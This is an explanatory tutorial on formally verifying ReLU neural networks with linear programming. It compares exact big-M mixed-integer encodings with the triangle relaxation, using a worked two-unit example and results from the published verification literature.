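# Big-M and triangle relaxations of ReLU units in linear programming

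## The question asked of the network, and why linear programming cannot take it as it stands

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove by calculation that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way on every input from a stated set. Testing cannot prove this for a region of real-valued inputs, because the region contains infinitely many points and a test run covers only some of them. Linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear expression under linear constraints, can represent most of what a network does, which is multiply by constants and add. But it cannot exactly represent the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, because no set of linear constraints describes both cases at once. There are two common ways to handle this. A big-M encoding describes the unit exactly but needs a variable that may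 only be 0 or 1. A triangle relaxation omits that variable but allows a slightly larger set of input-output pairs than the unit can produce.

### The network, the region and the property

A feed-forward ReLU network is a sequence of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a pre-activation s, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant called the bias, and then outputs z = max(0, s). The last layer usually omits the ReLU and outputs its weighted sums directly. The weights and biases are already set by training, so a verifier treats them as fixed numbers.

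The example used throughout is a network small enough to analyze by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units with pre-activations s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2. Their outputs are z1 = max(0, s1) and z2 = max(0, s2), and the network returns y = z1 + z2.

Published case studies are larger. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) covers 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property concerns an intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Under those conditions, the network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. For an image classifier, the usual region is a box around one picture, in which each pixel value may rise or fall by up to some small ε, and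 the usual property is that the score of the correct class stays above the others. In both cases, linear inequalities describe the region and the property.

A counterexample is an input in the region for which the real network violates the property. Looking for one is a feasibility problem, which means determining whether any assignment of numbers satisfies the inequalities of the region, the weighted sums of every layer, the equation z = max(0, s) for every unit, and the opposite of the property, all at once. A single satisfying assignment is a counterexample and settles the question. If there is none, the verifier has to prove that no counterexample exists, which Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* is more than having searched and found none.

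### The same question as a maximum

The feasibility question becomes an optimisation problem once the violation is measured as a number. In the ACAS Xu case, the violation is the clear-of-conflict score minus 1,500, and the verifier maximises it over the input region. The property holds if the maximum is zero or less; otherwise, the input that attains the maximum is a counterexample. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) sets up the classifier case the same way, by maximising the score of a rival class minus the score of the true one. This gives one problem per rival class, so nine for a network that reads handwritten digits. Classifiers often end in a softmax, a non-linear step that turns scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier can work with the scores before that step.

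*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) handles more complicated properties without new theory. It encodes any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" as extra network layers, ending in a single output whose sign shows whether the property holds. A solver can therefore stop once it has determined the sign of the optimum, though the exact value also gives the margin by which the property holds.

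Papers differ on whether to maximise or minimise. The convention from here on is to maximise a violation, so relaxations give upper bounds. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, instead minimises a safety margin, the true class's score minus the rival's, and so gets lower bounds from the same argument with the sign flipped. Bunel and colleagues also minimise. Their toy network takes inputs between −2 and 2 and computes y = −|x1 + x2| with two ReLUs, and the claim is that y always exceeds −5. The smallest y is −4, so the margin y + 5 is at least 1, or equivalently, the violation −5 − y is at most −1.

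In the running example, we can find the exact maximum of y by evaluating it at the four corners of the square. Each of z1 and z2 is convex because it is the larger of two linear functions, and a sum of convex functions is convex, so y is convex. Every point of the square is a weighted average of the corners, so the value of y there is at most the same weighted average of its corner values, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

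| x1 | x2 | s1 | s2 | z1 | z2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum of y is 2, so the property y ≤ 2.5 holds, while y ≤ 1.5 fails at (1, 1).

The trick does not work in general, because it needs a convex output and a single negative output weight can make the output non-convex. For example, −max(0, x1) − max(0, −x1) equals −1 at all four corners of the same square but 0 in the middle. Even when the output is convex, a box around a 28-by-28 image has 2^784 corners, which is too many to check.

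### Linear programs, and the bend in the ReLU

A linear program (LP) consists of real-valued variables, a list of linear equations and inequalities that they must satisfy, and a linear expression to maximise or minimise. A solver returns an optimal assignment, or reports that the constraints contradict each other or that the objective can improve without limit. The last cannot happen when the inputs lie in a bounded box, because the network's outputs are then bounded too. Some algorithms solve LPs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, adds that the simplex algorithm is often faster in practice, although its worst-case running time is exponential.

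The region, the weighted sums and the violation all fit this format, but the equation z = max(0, s) does not. If two points satisfy a set of linear constraints, so does every point on the straight segment between them. In the running example, s1 runs from −2 to 2, and the unit produces the pairs (s1, z1) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2). The midpoint of these pairs is (0, 1), which the unit cannot produce because it outputs 0 when its input is 0. Any set of linear constraints that allows both pairs, however many constraints it contains, also allows (0, 1).

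### Fixing the phases

A ReLU is linear on either side of a single bend, and its phase is the side that applies. In the active phase, s ≥ 0 and z = s; in the inactive phase, s ≤ 0 and z = 0. At s = 0 both hold, and Ehlers lets the unit count as either. Once a phase is chosen for every unit, each ReLU becomes one linear equation and one linear inequality. The network then computes a linear function plus a constant, and one LP finds the largest violation among the inputs that produce those phases, or shows that no such inputs exist.

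The running example has two units and therefore four phase patterns. The lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 cut the square into four triangles, one for each pattern. With both units active, y = 2·x1 and the LP's maximum is 2. With only the first active, y = x1 + x2, which reaches its maximum of 2 at (1, 1). With only the second active, y = x1 − x2, which reaches its maximum of 2 at (1, −1). With both inactive, y is 0 everywhere. The largest of the four maxima is 2, which agrees with the table. This method does not use convexity, so it would work on any ReLU network.

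This method can require too many LPs. The region often determines a unit's phase. For example, if s lies between 1 and 3 for every input in the box, the unit is active and only one case is needed. A unit whose lower bound l is negative and whose upper bound u is positive is undetermined, and n such units allow up to 2^n phase patterns. For one ACAS Xu network with all 300 units undetermined, that would be about 2 × 10^90 LPs. Katz and colleagues note that the naive approach, which gives the two cases of every ReLU to a general-purpose solver, leads to this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory, and they call it practical only for very small networks.

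Many of the 2^n patterns are empty, meaning that no input produces them. Huchette and colleagues give the count of non-empty patterns for a single hidden layer. Each unit changes phase along a hyperplane (a line, when there are two inputs), and n hyperplanes cut a space of d dimensions into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) pieces, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Three units on two inputs therefore give at most seven patterns out of eight. Fifty units on five inputs give at most 2,369,936 out of 2^50, which is roughly a million billion. Depth can undo this reduction, since each later layer cuts the pieces again. The same survey describes a network with a single input and four units per layer whose output has 4^L linear pieces after L layers. With ten layers, or forty units in all, that is more than a million pieces. A verifier also has to find out which patterns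 are empty, and checking a given pattern generally takes an LP of its own.

### How hard the problem is in general

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that no method is likely to avoid the enumeration on every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

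Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes a network input x, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x expresses "not". A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 needs only one ReLU, because 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 if none is. The formula has a solution exactly when the sum of the clause outputs can reach the number of clauses.

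Network inputs are real numbers, so the proof has to force them to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the method Katz and colleagues used for this fails. It requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, which was meant to keep x within ε of 0 or 1. But for small ε, the input x = 2ε gives 0 and passes. Sälzer and Lange instead require max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) to equal ½, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, membership in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the certificate, without showing that it can always be written in few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange guess each ReLU's phase instead, then solve one LP.

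So the theorem holds, and the repaired argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLU phases, since the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. The problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier. A counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but no one knows how to give a short certificate, in general, that no counterexample exists.

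### Exact search or a larger set

One way to keep the problem exact is to write it as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, each undetermined unit gets one such variable, which is either 0 or 1 and records the unit's phase. The problem is still hard, because deciding whether a MILP has any solution is itself NP-complete. However, mature off-the-shelf MILP solvers can often rule out large groups of phase patterns without checking each one.

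The other response is to give up exactness. A relaxation is a problem that allows every solution of the original and possibly others. A relaxation without the whole-number variables is an ordinary LP. Its maximum is at least the true maximum, because every run of the network is still a candidate. Some candidates may be spurious solutions, which no run produces, such as the pair (0, 1) above.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer, yes or no. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020) specify in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a complete verifier's answer of "violated" must also be correct. In exact arithmetic, and given enough time, a MILP method is both sound and complete. A single LP relaxation is sound but incomplete, because it can return "unknown". Relaxation does not entirely avoid the complexity barrier either.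 Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the perturbation radius that a complete one would.

In the running example, the property y ≤ 2.5 is true because y never exceeds 2. A relaxation with a maximum of 2.4 would prove it, but one with a maximum of 2.6 would not, even though the property is still true.

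## Encoding an undetermined ReLU exactly: bounds, a 0–1 variable and the constant M

A mixed-integer encoding of a network starts from a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the pre-activation s of each ReLU unit. These bounds determine whether the unit needs a 0–1 variable and, if it does, supply the constants in its constraints. They must hold for every input in the region, but they do not have to be the exact minimum and maximum of s. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for every value in the network, one layer at a time.

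### Bounds by interval arithmetic

Suppose that a unit computes s = w1·v1 + … + wn·vn + b, and that each incoming value vj lies between lowj and highj. A term with a positive weight is largest when vj equals highj, and a term with a negative weight is largest when vj equals lowj. Adding up the largest value of every term gives u, and adding up the smallest gives l:

- u = b + (sum of wj·highj over the positive weights) + (sum of wj·lowj over the negative weights)
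- l = b + (sum of wj·lowj over the positive weights) + (sum of wj·highj over the negative weights)

The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output z lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). These two numbers then bound z as an input to the next layer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, split each weight matrix into its positive and negative parts, so computing the bounds for a whole layer takes only a few matrix products.

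In the running example, both weights of s1 = x1 + x2 are 1, so l = −1 − 1 = −2 and u = 1 + 1 = 2. In s2 = x1 − x2, the weight of x2 is −1, so s2 reaches its maximum of 2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, and its minimum of −2 at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. The outputs z1 and z2 therefore each lie between 0 and 2, and y = z1 + z2 lies between 0 and 4.

The bounds on s1 and s2 are exact, because corners of the square attain them. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, this is true of any first hidden layer whose inputs vary independently, as they do in a box. The bound of 4 on y is not exact, because z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and z2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each output and does not track their dependence on the same inputs. The resulting error tends to accumulate in deeper networks. Here, a single layer already makes the bound too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5.

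### Sorting the units by phase

The verifier writes z = s for a unit with l ≥ 0 and z = 0 for a unit with u ≤ 0, and neither case needs a 0–1 variable. All other units are undetermined, including both units in the running example.

Loose bounds can misclassify a unit only by leaving it undetermined when it is in fact always active or always inactive. Suppose a second hidden layer contained a unit with pre-activation y − 3. Interval arithmetic gives it the range −3 to 1 and so leaves it undetermined. But y never exceeds 2, so the unit is inactive for every input. The encoding then includes an unnecessary 0–1 variable, which may slow the solver but does not change the answer.

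The number of units that remain undetermined varies a lot between networks. Tjeng and colleagues counted them for classifiers of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used interval arithmetic first, then linear programs for the units still undetermined. In one network with 48,064 ReLUs, an average of 312 per image stayed undetermined. This reduces the number of phase patterns from 2^48,064 to 2^312, which is still far too many to list but gives a solver much less to search.

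Training matters as well as size. Two of their networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each. The one trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss had 121 undetermined units on average and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify. The one trained on adversarial examples had 546 and took 136 seconds. The undetermined units may not explain the whole difference in time, since the bounds also ruled out more rival digits in the network that was faster to verify (6.6 of the nine on average, against 3.1).

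The size of the input region also affects how tight the bounds are. Tjeng and colleagues tried computing the bounds once, for all valid images, and reusing them for the small box around each test image. These bounds are valid because the box lies inside the larger set, but looser. The average time on the faster of those two networks rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds per image, not counting the hour it took to compute the reusable bounds.

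### Four constraints and a switch

For an undetermined unit, the verifier adds a 0–1 variable δ, which is 1 in the active phase and 0 in the inactive phase. It also picks a large constant M, from which the encoding takes its name, and writes four constraints:

- z ≥ s
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ s + M(1 − δ)
- z ≤ Mδ

The lower limits on z hold in both phases because max(0, s) is never below s or 0. The value of δ determines which of the upper limits is tight and which is loose.

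These constraints describe the ReLU exactly, as can be checked for each value of δ. If δ = 1, the upper limits are z ≤ s and z ≤ M. Since z ≥ s, the first limit gives z = s, and z ≥ 0 then gives s ≥ 0. This is the active phase, with the added condition s ≤ M. If δ = 0, the upper limits are z ≤ s + M and z ≤ 0. Since z ≥ 0, the second limit gives z = 0, and z ≥ s then gives s ≤ 0. This is the inactive phase, with the added condition s ≥ −M.

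So the constraints allow exactly the pairs (s, max(0, s)) with s between −M and M. At s = 0, δ can take either value, but both force z = 0, which rules out the spurious pair (0, 1). The encoding is exact for the region as long as s stays between −M and M for every input in it.

In the running example, M = 2 is large enough. The MILP has real variables x1, x2, z1 and z2 and 0–1 variables δ1 and δ2. It maximises z1 + z2 subject to the box and four constraints per unit, with s1 and s2 written as x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The four settings of δ1 and δ2 correspond to the four phase patterns described earlier, and the MILP's maximum is 2, which is the true maximum.

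### Replacing M by the unit's own bounds

M does a different job in each of the upper limits. In z ≤ s + M(1 − δ) it matters only when δ = 0, and it has to be at least as large as the distance that s can fall below zero. In z ≤ Mδ it matters only when δ = 1, and it has to be at least as large as s can get. The bounds l and u already limit both, so the verifier can write

- z ≤ s − l(1 − δ)
- z ≤ uδ

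and keep z ≥ s and z ≥ 0 as they are.

The same two cases show that the encoding stays exact. With δ = 1 the constraints give z = s and 0 ≤ s ≤ u. With δ = 0 they give z = 0 and l ≤ s ≤ 0. Together, the two cases allow every correct pair (s, z) with l ≤ s ≤ u. Every input in the region produces an s in this range, so the new constants exclude no input. If some inputs attain l and u, any smaller constants would exclude them.

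For both units in the running example, −l and u are 2, so the substitution gives the same constraints as M = 2, but it matters when units have different bounds. A single M for the whole network must be at least the largest |l| or |u| of any unit, as Liu and colleagues state. If one unit's pre-activation can reach 400, then M must be at least 400 even for a unit whose pre-activation stays between −1 and 9, although the constants 1 and 9 would be enough for that unit.

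### What goes wrong when M is too small

Liu and colleagues warn that the encoding "may lead to error" if the constant is too small. This is the worst kind of error for a verifier, because the verifier can then certify a false property.

With M = 0.5 in the running example, the constraints allow only inputs for which s1 and s2 both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. These inputs form a diamond around the origin that covers one eighth of the square. Within the diamond, y is at most 0.5 + 0.5, which it reaches at (0.5, 0), so the exact search reports a maximum of 1. The verifier would then certify that y stays below 1.5, even though the input (1, 1) gives y = 2. The constraints exclude that input because it makes s1 = 2, which requires z1 to be at least 2, while the upper limit z1 ≤ 0.5·δ1 allows at most 0.5.

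If M is too small, the encoding removes real candidates, so the maximum can be too low. The argument for soundness then fails, because it relies on a relaxation only adding candidates, which cannot lower the maximum. The solver gives no warning, because it has correctly solved the problem it was given. Running the network on the solver's answer does not reveal the error either, since the network does return 1 at (0.5, 0).

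A correct answer does not show that the constant M is valid. With M = 1, the constraints exclude half of the square, but the computed maximum of y is still 2, the correct value. This happens only because y equals 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1, and the constraints still allow the midpoint of that edge, (1, 0). If the property concerned z1 alone, the same encoding would give a maximum of 1 instead of the true maximum of 2.

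Testing the encoding at a single input can catch many such mistakes with little computation. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, observe that fixing the input of a correct encoding also fixes every other variable, apart from the δ of a unit whose pre-activation is exactly 0. In a correct encoding, every input in the region therefore extends to a solution, and running the network once gives that solution. So a verifier can leave out the property, fix the input to (1, 1) and check whether the constraints have a solution. With M = 0.5 they have none, so the constant is invalid. Passing such checks does not prove that M is valid, which requires bounds that hold for the whole region.

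Sherlock, the tool presented in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017), is less exposed to the problem because it also searches with the real network. It first takes gradient steps to reach a high output, then uses a MILP to check whether any input beats that output by at least 0.001. If the solver finds one, the gradient search resumes from there. Otherwise, Sherlock reports the best output so far plus 0.001 as its upper bound. In the running example, once the gradient search has reached (1, 1), Sherlock would report a valid bound of 2.001 even with M = 0.5. But if the gradient search gets stuck on another network, the final answer depends on the MILP, and therefore on M.

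An early case study shows which verification results depend on M. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, examined a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Its network has three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and outputs one score for pushing the cart right and another for pushing it left. In each of four queries, the solver searched among states where pushing right was the better choice for one in which the score for right did not exceed the score for left by a set margin. Three queries had no solution, so they concluded that the controller behaves correctly in those cases. For the fourth, the solver took less than a second to find a state in which the controller favours the wrong direction. Running the network on that state can confirm the fault whatever the value of M. The other three results cannot be checked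 this way and are reliable only if M is large enough, and the paper defines M as "sufficiently large".

### What goes wrong when M is too large

In exact arithmetic, making M larger than necessary slows the solver but doesn't change the answer. In the running example, the maximum is still 2 with M = 10 and would be 2 with M = 1,000, because the two-case argument works for any valid M. In practice, very large constants can also cause numerical errors because of the solver's rounding tolerances.

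A large M slows MILP solvers because they usually begin by letting δ take fractional values. With M = 10, this lets y reach 11, a worse bound than the 4 from interval arithmetic. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) gave this weakness as their reason for computing small constants.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of moderately enlarging the bounds. On the digit classifier that had taken 3.5 seconds per image to verify, they replaced each unit's l and u with −M and M, where M was the larger of −l and u. The average time rose to 4,598 seconds. The main search took 133 seconds, up from 0.08, and computing bounds beforehand took the rest.

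That factor of about 1,300 probably overstates the benefit of separate constants alone. A range from −M to M contains zero for every unit, so if the test also used that range when sorting the units, it would have counted none as determined. The test was partly meant to represent the encoding of Cheng and colleagues, which uses one symmetric constant per unit but drops the 0–1 variable wherever the bounds fix the phase.

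### Who introduced what

Encoding piecewise linear functions with 0–1 variables is older than its use on neural networks. Dutta and colleagues note that the technique is standard in optimisation textbooks, and Lomuscio and Maganti credit Katz and colleagues with an informal version for single neurons. In 2017, a series of papers, written partly in parallel, applied it to whole networks.

In May 2017, Cheng and colleagues published an encoding that computed a constant M for each unit by interval arithmetic. A month later, Lomuscio and Maganti gave a formal statement for whole networks, with a theorem that an output set is reachable exactly when the MILP has a solution. The survey by Liu and colleagues calls Lomuscio and Maganti's method NSVerify. It presents NSVerify as using one large M for the whole network, and MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, as extending it by computing bounds.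 This order is helpful for learning the encoding but does not quite match the dates, since Cheng and colleagues' separate constants came before NSVerify. In December, Fischetti and Jo used separate constants for the two phases. They did not claim the model as new, because others had independently proposed a similar one for counting a network's linear pieces.

| Work | Constants | How the authors choose them | Value of the 0–1 variable when the unit is active |
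|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | one M per unit | interval arithmetic | 1 |
| Lomuscio and Maganti | one M in all | "sufficiently large" | 0 |
| Dutta and colleagues | one M in all | very large, or a quick estimate from the weights and the input box | 0 |
| Fischetti and Jo | two per unit | a small MILP for each bound | 0 |
| Tjeng and colleagues | l and u per unit | interval arithmetic, then linear programs where needed | 1 |

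The papers use different conventions for δ (last column), so constraints copied from one paper can be wrong in code based on another. Three of the five use the opposite convention to this report's, so their δ corresponds to 1 − δ here.

The papers also write the constraints in different but equivalent forms. Cheng and colleagues list six constraints per unit. In the notation used here, the extra two are s ≤ Mδ and s + M(1 − δ) ≥ 0. Both are redundant, because z ≥ s and z ≤ Mδ imply the first, and z ≥ 0 and z ≤ s + M(1 − δ) imply the second.

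Fischetti and Jo split the pre-activation s into a positive and a negative part, s = z − r, with z ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0. These constraints still allow z = r = 1 when s = 0, although a ReLU with input 0 must output 0, so they add a 0–1 variable δ that forces either z or r to be zero. Substituting r = z − s turns r ≥ 0 into z ≥ s, and the upper limit r ≤ −l(1 − δ) into z ≤ s − l(1 − δ), which gives the encoding with l and u.

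Fischetti and Jo pass the "either z or r" condition to the solver as an indicator constraint, a rule of the form "if δ = 1, then r ≤ 0". Modern solvers accept such rules and either convert them into big-M inequalities or handle them within the search. The user doesn't have to choose M, but the variables still need bounds. Fischetti and Jo found the bounds that solvers derive on their own rather inaccurate, and it is safer to supply computed ones.

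The same constraints are also useful outside verification. *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019) trains networks to imitate a complicated process and then encodes them inside a larger planning problem. In an oil production example, ten networks approximate the flow of oil, gas and water through pipes. The planning problem also restricts the networks' outputs, and Grimstad and Andersson use those restrictions to tighten the bounds on the hidden units, working backwards from output to input. In one case they report, within the time available, the solver found an optimal plan with this tightening and no feasible plan without it.

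## Letting the 0–1 variable take fractions: from big-M to the triangle

The big-M encoding is a linear program except that each δ must be 0 or 1. Replacing this requirement with 0 ≤ δ ≤ 1 gives an ordinary LP, called the LP relaxation of the encoding. In the running example, where l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, setting δ = ½ turns the upper limits on z into z ≤ s + 1 and z ≤ 1. At s = 0, z can then be anything from 0 to 1, so the relaxation again allows the spurious pair (0, 1).

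A fractional δ does not correspond to anything in the network, and δ does not appear in the objective, so we only need to know which pairs (s, z) are possible for at least one value of δ. A short calculation finds these pairs and removes δ from the problem.

### Eliminating δ

Write M− for the constant that limits z in the inactive phase and M+ for the one in the active phase. Both are positive, M− is at least −l, and M+ is at least u. The upper limits are then

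- z ≤ s + M−(1 − δ)
- z ≤ M+δ

Now hold s fixed and let δ rise from 0 to 1. The limit s + M−(1 − δ) falls from s + M− to s, while the limit M+δ rises from 0 to M+. Since z has to respect both, it can go highest where they are equal:

s + M−(1 − δ) = M+δ, which gives δ = (s + M−)/(M+ + M−).

This δ lies between 0 and 1 because s lies between −M− and M+. Putting it into z ≤ M+δ gives

z ≤ M+(s + M−)/(M+ + M−).

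Any lower z satisfies both limits at the same δ, and the constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s do not involve δ. The relaxed encoding therefore allows exactly the pairs that satisfy z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and this new upper limit. Bunel and colleagues derive the limit in essentially this way, and *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) uses the same value of δ.

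With the unit's own bounds as constants, M− = −l and M+ = u, the constraints become

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

This is the triangle relaxation. Its corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and its upper edge runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). In the running example, the upper edge gives the constraint z ≤ (s + 2)/2. The bounds on s need no separate constraints, because the upper-edge constraint and z ≥ 0 together imply s ≥ l, and the upper-edge constraint and z ≥ s imply s ≤ u.

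The formula is valid only for an undetermined unit. If l = 1 and u = 3, the unit is always active, but the formula gives z ≤ 3(s − 1)/2, which is compatible with z ≥ s only at s = 3. Like an M that is too small, it would remove real inputs from the problem. The big-M constraints remain correct, since δ = 1 still gives z = s. The elimination fails because M− = −1 is negative, so both limits rise with δ and the best choice is δ = 1. Bunel and colleagues avoid the error by adjusting the bounds before applying the formula. For instance, replacing l = 1 with l = 0 gives z ≤ s, which is exact.

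### Ehlers's construction

The triangle originated in 2017, when Ehlers wrote down its three constraints directly from a picture of the ReLU between l and u with the triangle shaded in. He did not derive them from the big-M encoding and had no 0–1 variable to relax. In his verifier, Planet, a satisfiability solver (a program that searches for true-or-false assignments) chooses the phases, and an LP checks whether the phases chosen so far are still possible. The triangle gives that LP a linear description of the units whose phases are still open, which is why many papers call it the Planet relaxation.

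Bunel and colleagues later showed that relaxing the big-M encoding leads to the same set. Recent papers often present the big-M encoding first and then derive the triangle from it. For example, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) starts from the exact encoding, lets δ range over [0, 1], and then eliminates δ to reach Planet's constraints.

The triangle gives a smaller LP, with three constraints per undetermined unit instead of four constraints and an extra variable. Its upper edge can also be written without division. The lecture notes *Verification* (Wong, 2022) give it in a form equivalent to (u − l)z ≤ u(s − l), which is convenient when the bounds are whole numbers or exact fractions.

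### Why no smaller convex set will do

The feasible set of an LP is convex, so the tightest relaxation that linear constraints on s and z can give is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. Between l and u, that hull is the triangle.

One half of the proof is to check that the triangle contains the graph. On the inactive piece, z = 0 and the upper edge is at least 0 because s ≥ l. On the active piece, z = s and the upper edge exceeds s by −l(u − s)/(u − l), which is nonnegative because s ≤ u. Since the triangle is convex and contains the graph, it contains the graph's convex hull.

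For the other half, take any pair (s, z) in the triangle and give its corners these weights:

- a = z/u for the corner (u, u)
- b = (z − s)/(−l) for the corner (l, 0)
- c = 1 − a − b for the corner (0, 0)

The weights add to 1. The weighted average of the corners has second coordinate au = z and first coordinate au + bl = z + (s − z) = s, so it is the pair we started with. The constraint z ≥ 0 makes a non-negative, z ≥ s makes b non-negative, and the upper-edge constraint rearranges to c ≥ 0. Every pair in the triangle is therefore a weighted average of three pairs that the ReLU produces. Any convex set that contains the graph must contain all such averages, so it contains the whole triangle.

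None of the three constraints is redundant. Gokavarapu (2025) proves this for the upper edge in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* by noting that it touches the hull along a full side, from (l, 0) to (u, u), so dropping it would enlarge the set.

A fractional δ is the share of the average that comes from the active phase. In terms of the weights a and b, the limit z ≤ uδ becomes a ≤ δ, and z ≤ s − l(1 − δ) becomes b ≤ 1 − δ, so δ can be anything from a to a + c. It has this range because the point (0, 0) belongs to both phases, so its weight c can count towards either. For the spurious pair (0, 1) in the running example, a = b = ½ and c = 0, so δ must be ½. Gokavarapu's version of the elimination always uses the smallest possible share, δ = z/u.

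In integer programming, an encoding is sharp if its LP relaxation, after the extra variables are eliminated, is the convex hull of the set being encoded. It is ideal if, in addition, every corner of the relaxed set has whole-number values for the 0–1 variables. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) show in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* that the big-M encoding with l and u is ideal for a ReLU with a single input. The relaxed set in (s, z, δ) is a tetrahedron with corners (l, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (u, u, 1), and δ is 0 or 1 at all of them. Dropping δ merges the two corners at the origin and leaves the triangle.

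This analysis covers one unit and only the variables s and z. Anderson and colleagues also show that the same relaxation can be far from the hull when the several inputs that make up s are treated as variables too. This is why optimisation researchers can call the big-M relaxation weak even though verification researchers call the triangle optimal.

### How loose the triangle is

The lower sides of the triangle lie on the ReLU itself, so the relaxation can overestimate a unit's output z but not underestimate it. In a network with one hidden layer, only units whose output has a positive weight in the objective can therefore cause error, because the LP raises their z to the upper edge. If the weight is negative, the LP lowers z to its exact value.

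The height of the upper edge above the ReLU is u(s − l)/(u − l) when s is negative, which grows with s, and −l(u − s)/(u − l) when s is positive, which shrinks with s. It is therefore greatest at s = 0:

greatest height = −lu/(u − l)

The area comes from the usual formula for a triangle. The base, from (l, 0) to (0, 0), has length −l and the opposite corner is u above it, so

area = −lu/2

Both formulas give zero when l or u reaches zero, which is when the unit's phase becomes fixed. In between, they respond differently to a change in the bounds:

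| l | u | Area | Greatest height |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.82 |
| −0.5 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.47 |
| −10 | 10 | 50 | 5 |

Halving either bound halves the area. The height depends mostly on the bound nearer to zero, because the height is always less than the smaller of −l and u and at least half of it. For the unit with l = −1 and u = 9, halving u lowers the height only from 0.90 to 0.82, while halving l lowers it to 0.47. With l fixed at −1, increasing u to a million would leave the height below 1 but raise the area to half a million. Tightening the bound nearer to zero is therefore the more effective way to reduce the worst error at a unit.

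The height is an error in z at a given s. It also occurs on the inactive side, where, as Grimstad and Andersson point out, a relaxed unit can have a positive output even though its pre-activation is negative. In the running example, z can be as high as 0.5 at s = −1, while the real unit outputs 0.

### The running example, with a good M and a bad one

With M = 2, which is the same as using l and u, the upper edges are z1 ≤ (s1 + 2)/2 and z2 ≤ (s2 + 2)/2. Since s1 + s2 = 2·x1, adding them gives

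y = z1 + z2 ≤ (s1 + s2 + 4)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The LP's maximum is 3, reached for example at the input (1, 1) with z1 = 2 and z2 = 1. The real network has z2 = 0 there and returns 2. The bound of 3 improves on the 4 from interval arithmetic but is still too high to prove y ≤ 2.5.

The relaxation of each unit is as tight as a convex set in s and z can be, but the bound is still off by 1 because the relaxation lets the LP average over different inputs for different units. The pair (s2, z2) = (0, 1) is the average of (−2, 0) and (2, 2), which the network produces at the inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The pair (s1, z1) = (2, 2) is possible only at the input (1, 1). Anderson and colleagues note that, in general, combining ideal encodings of single units need not give an ideal encoding of the network.

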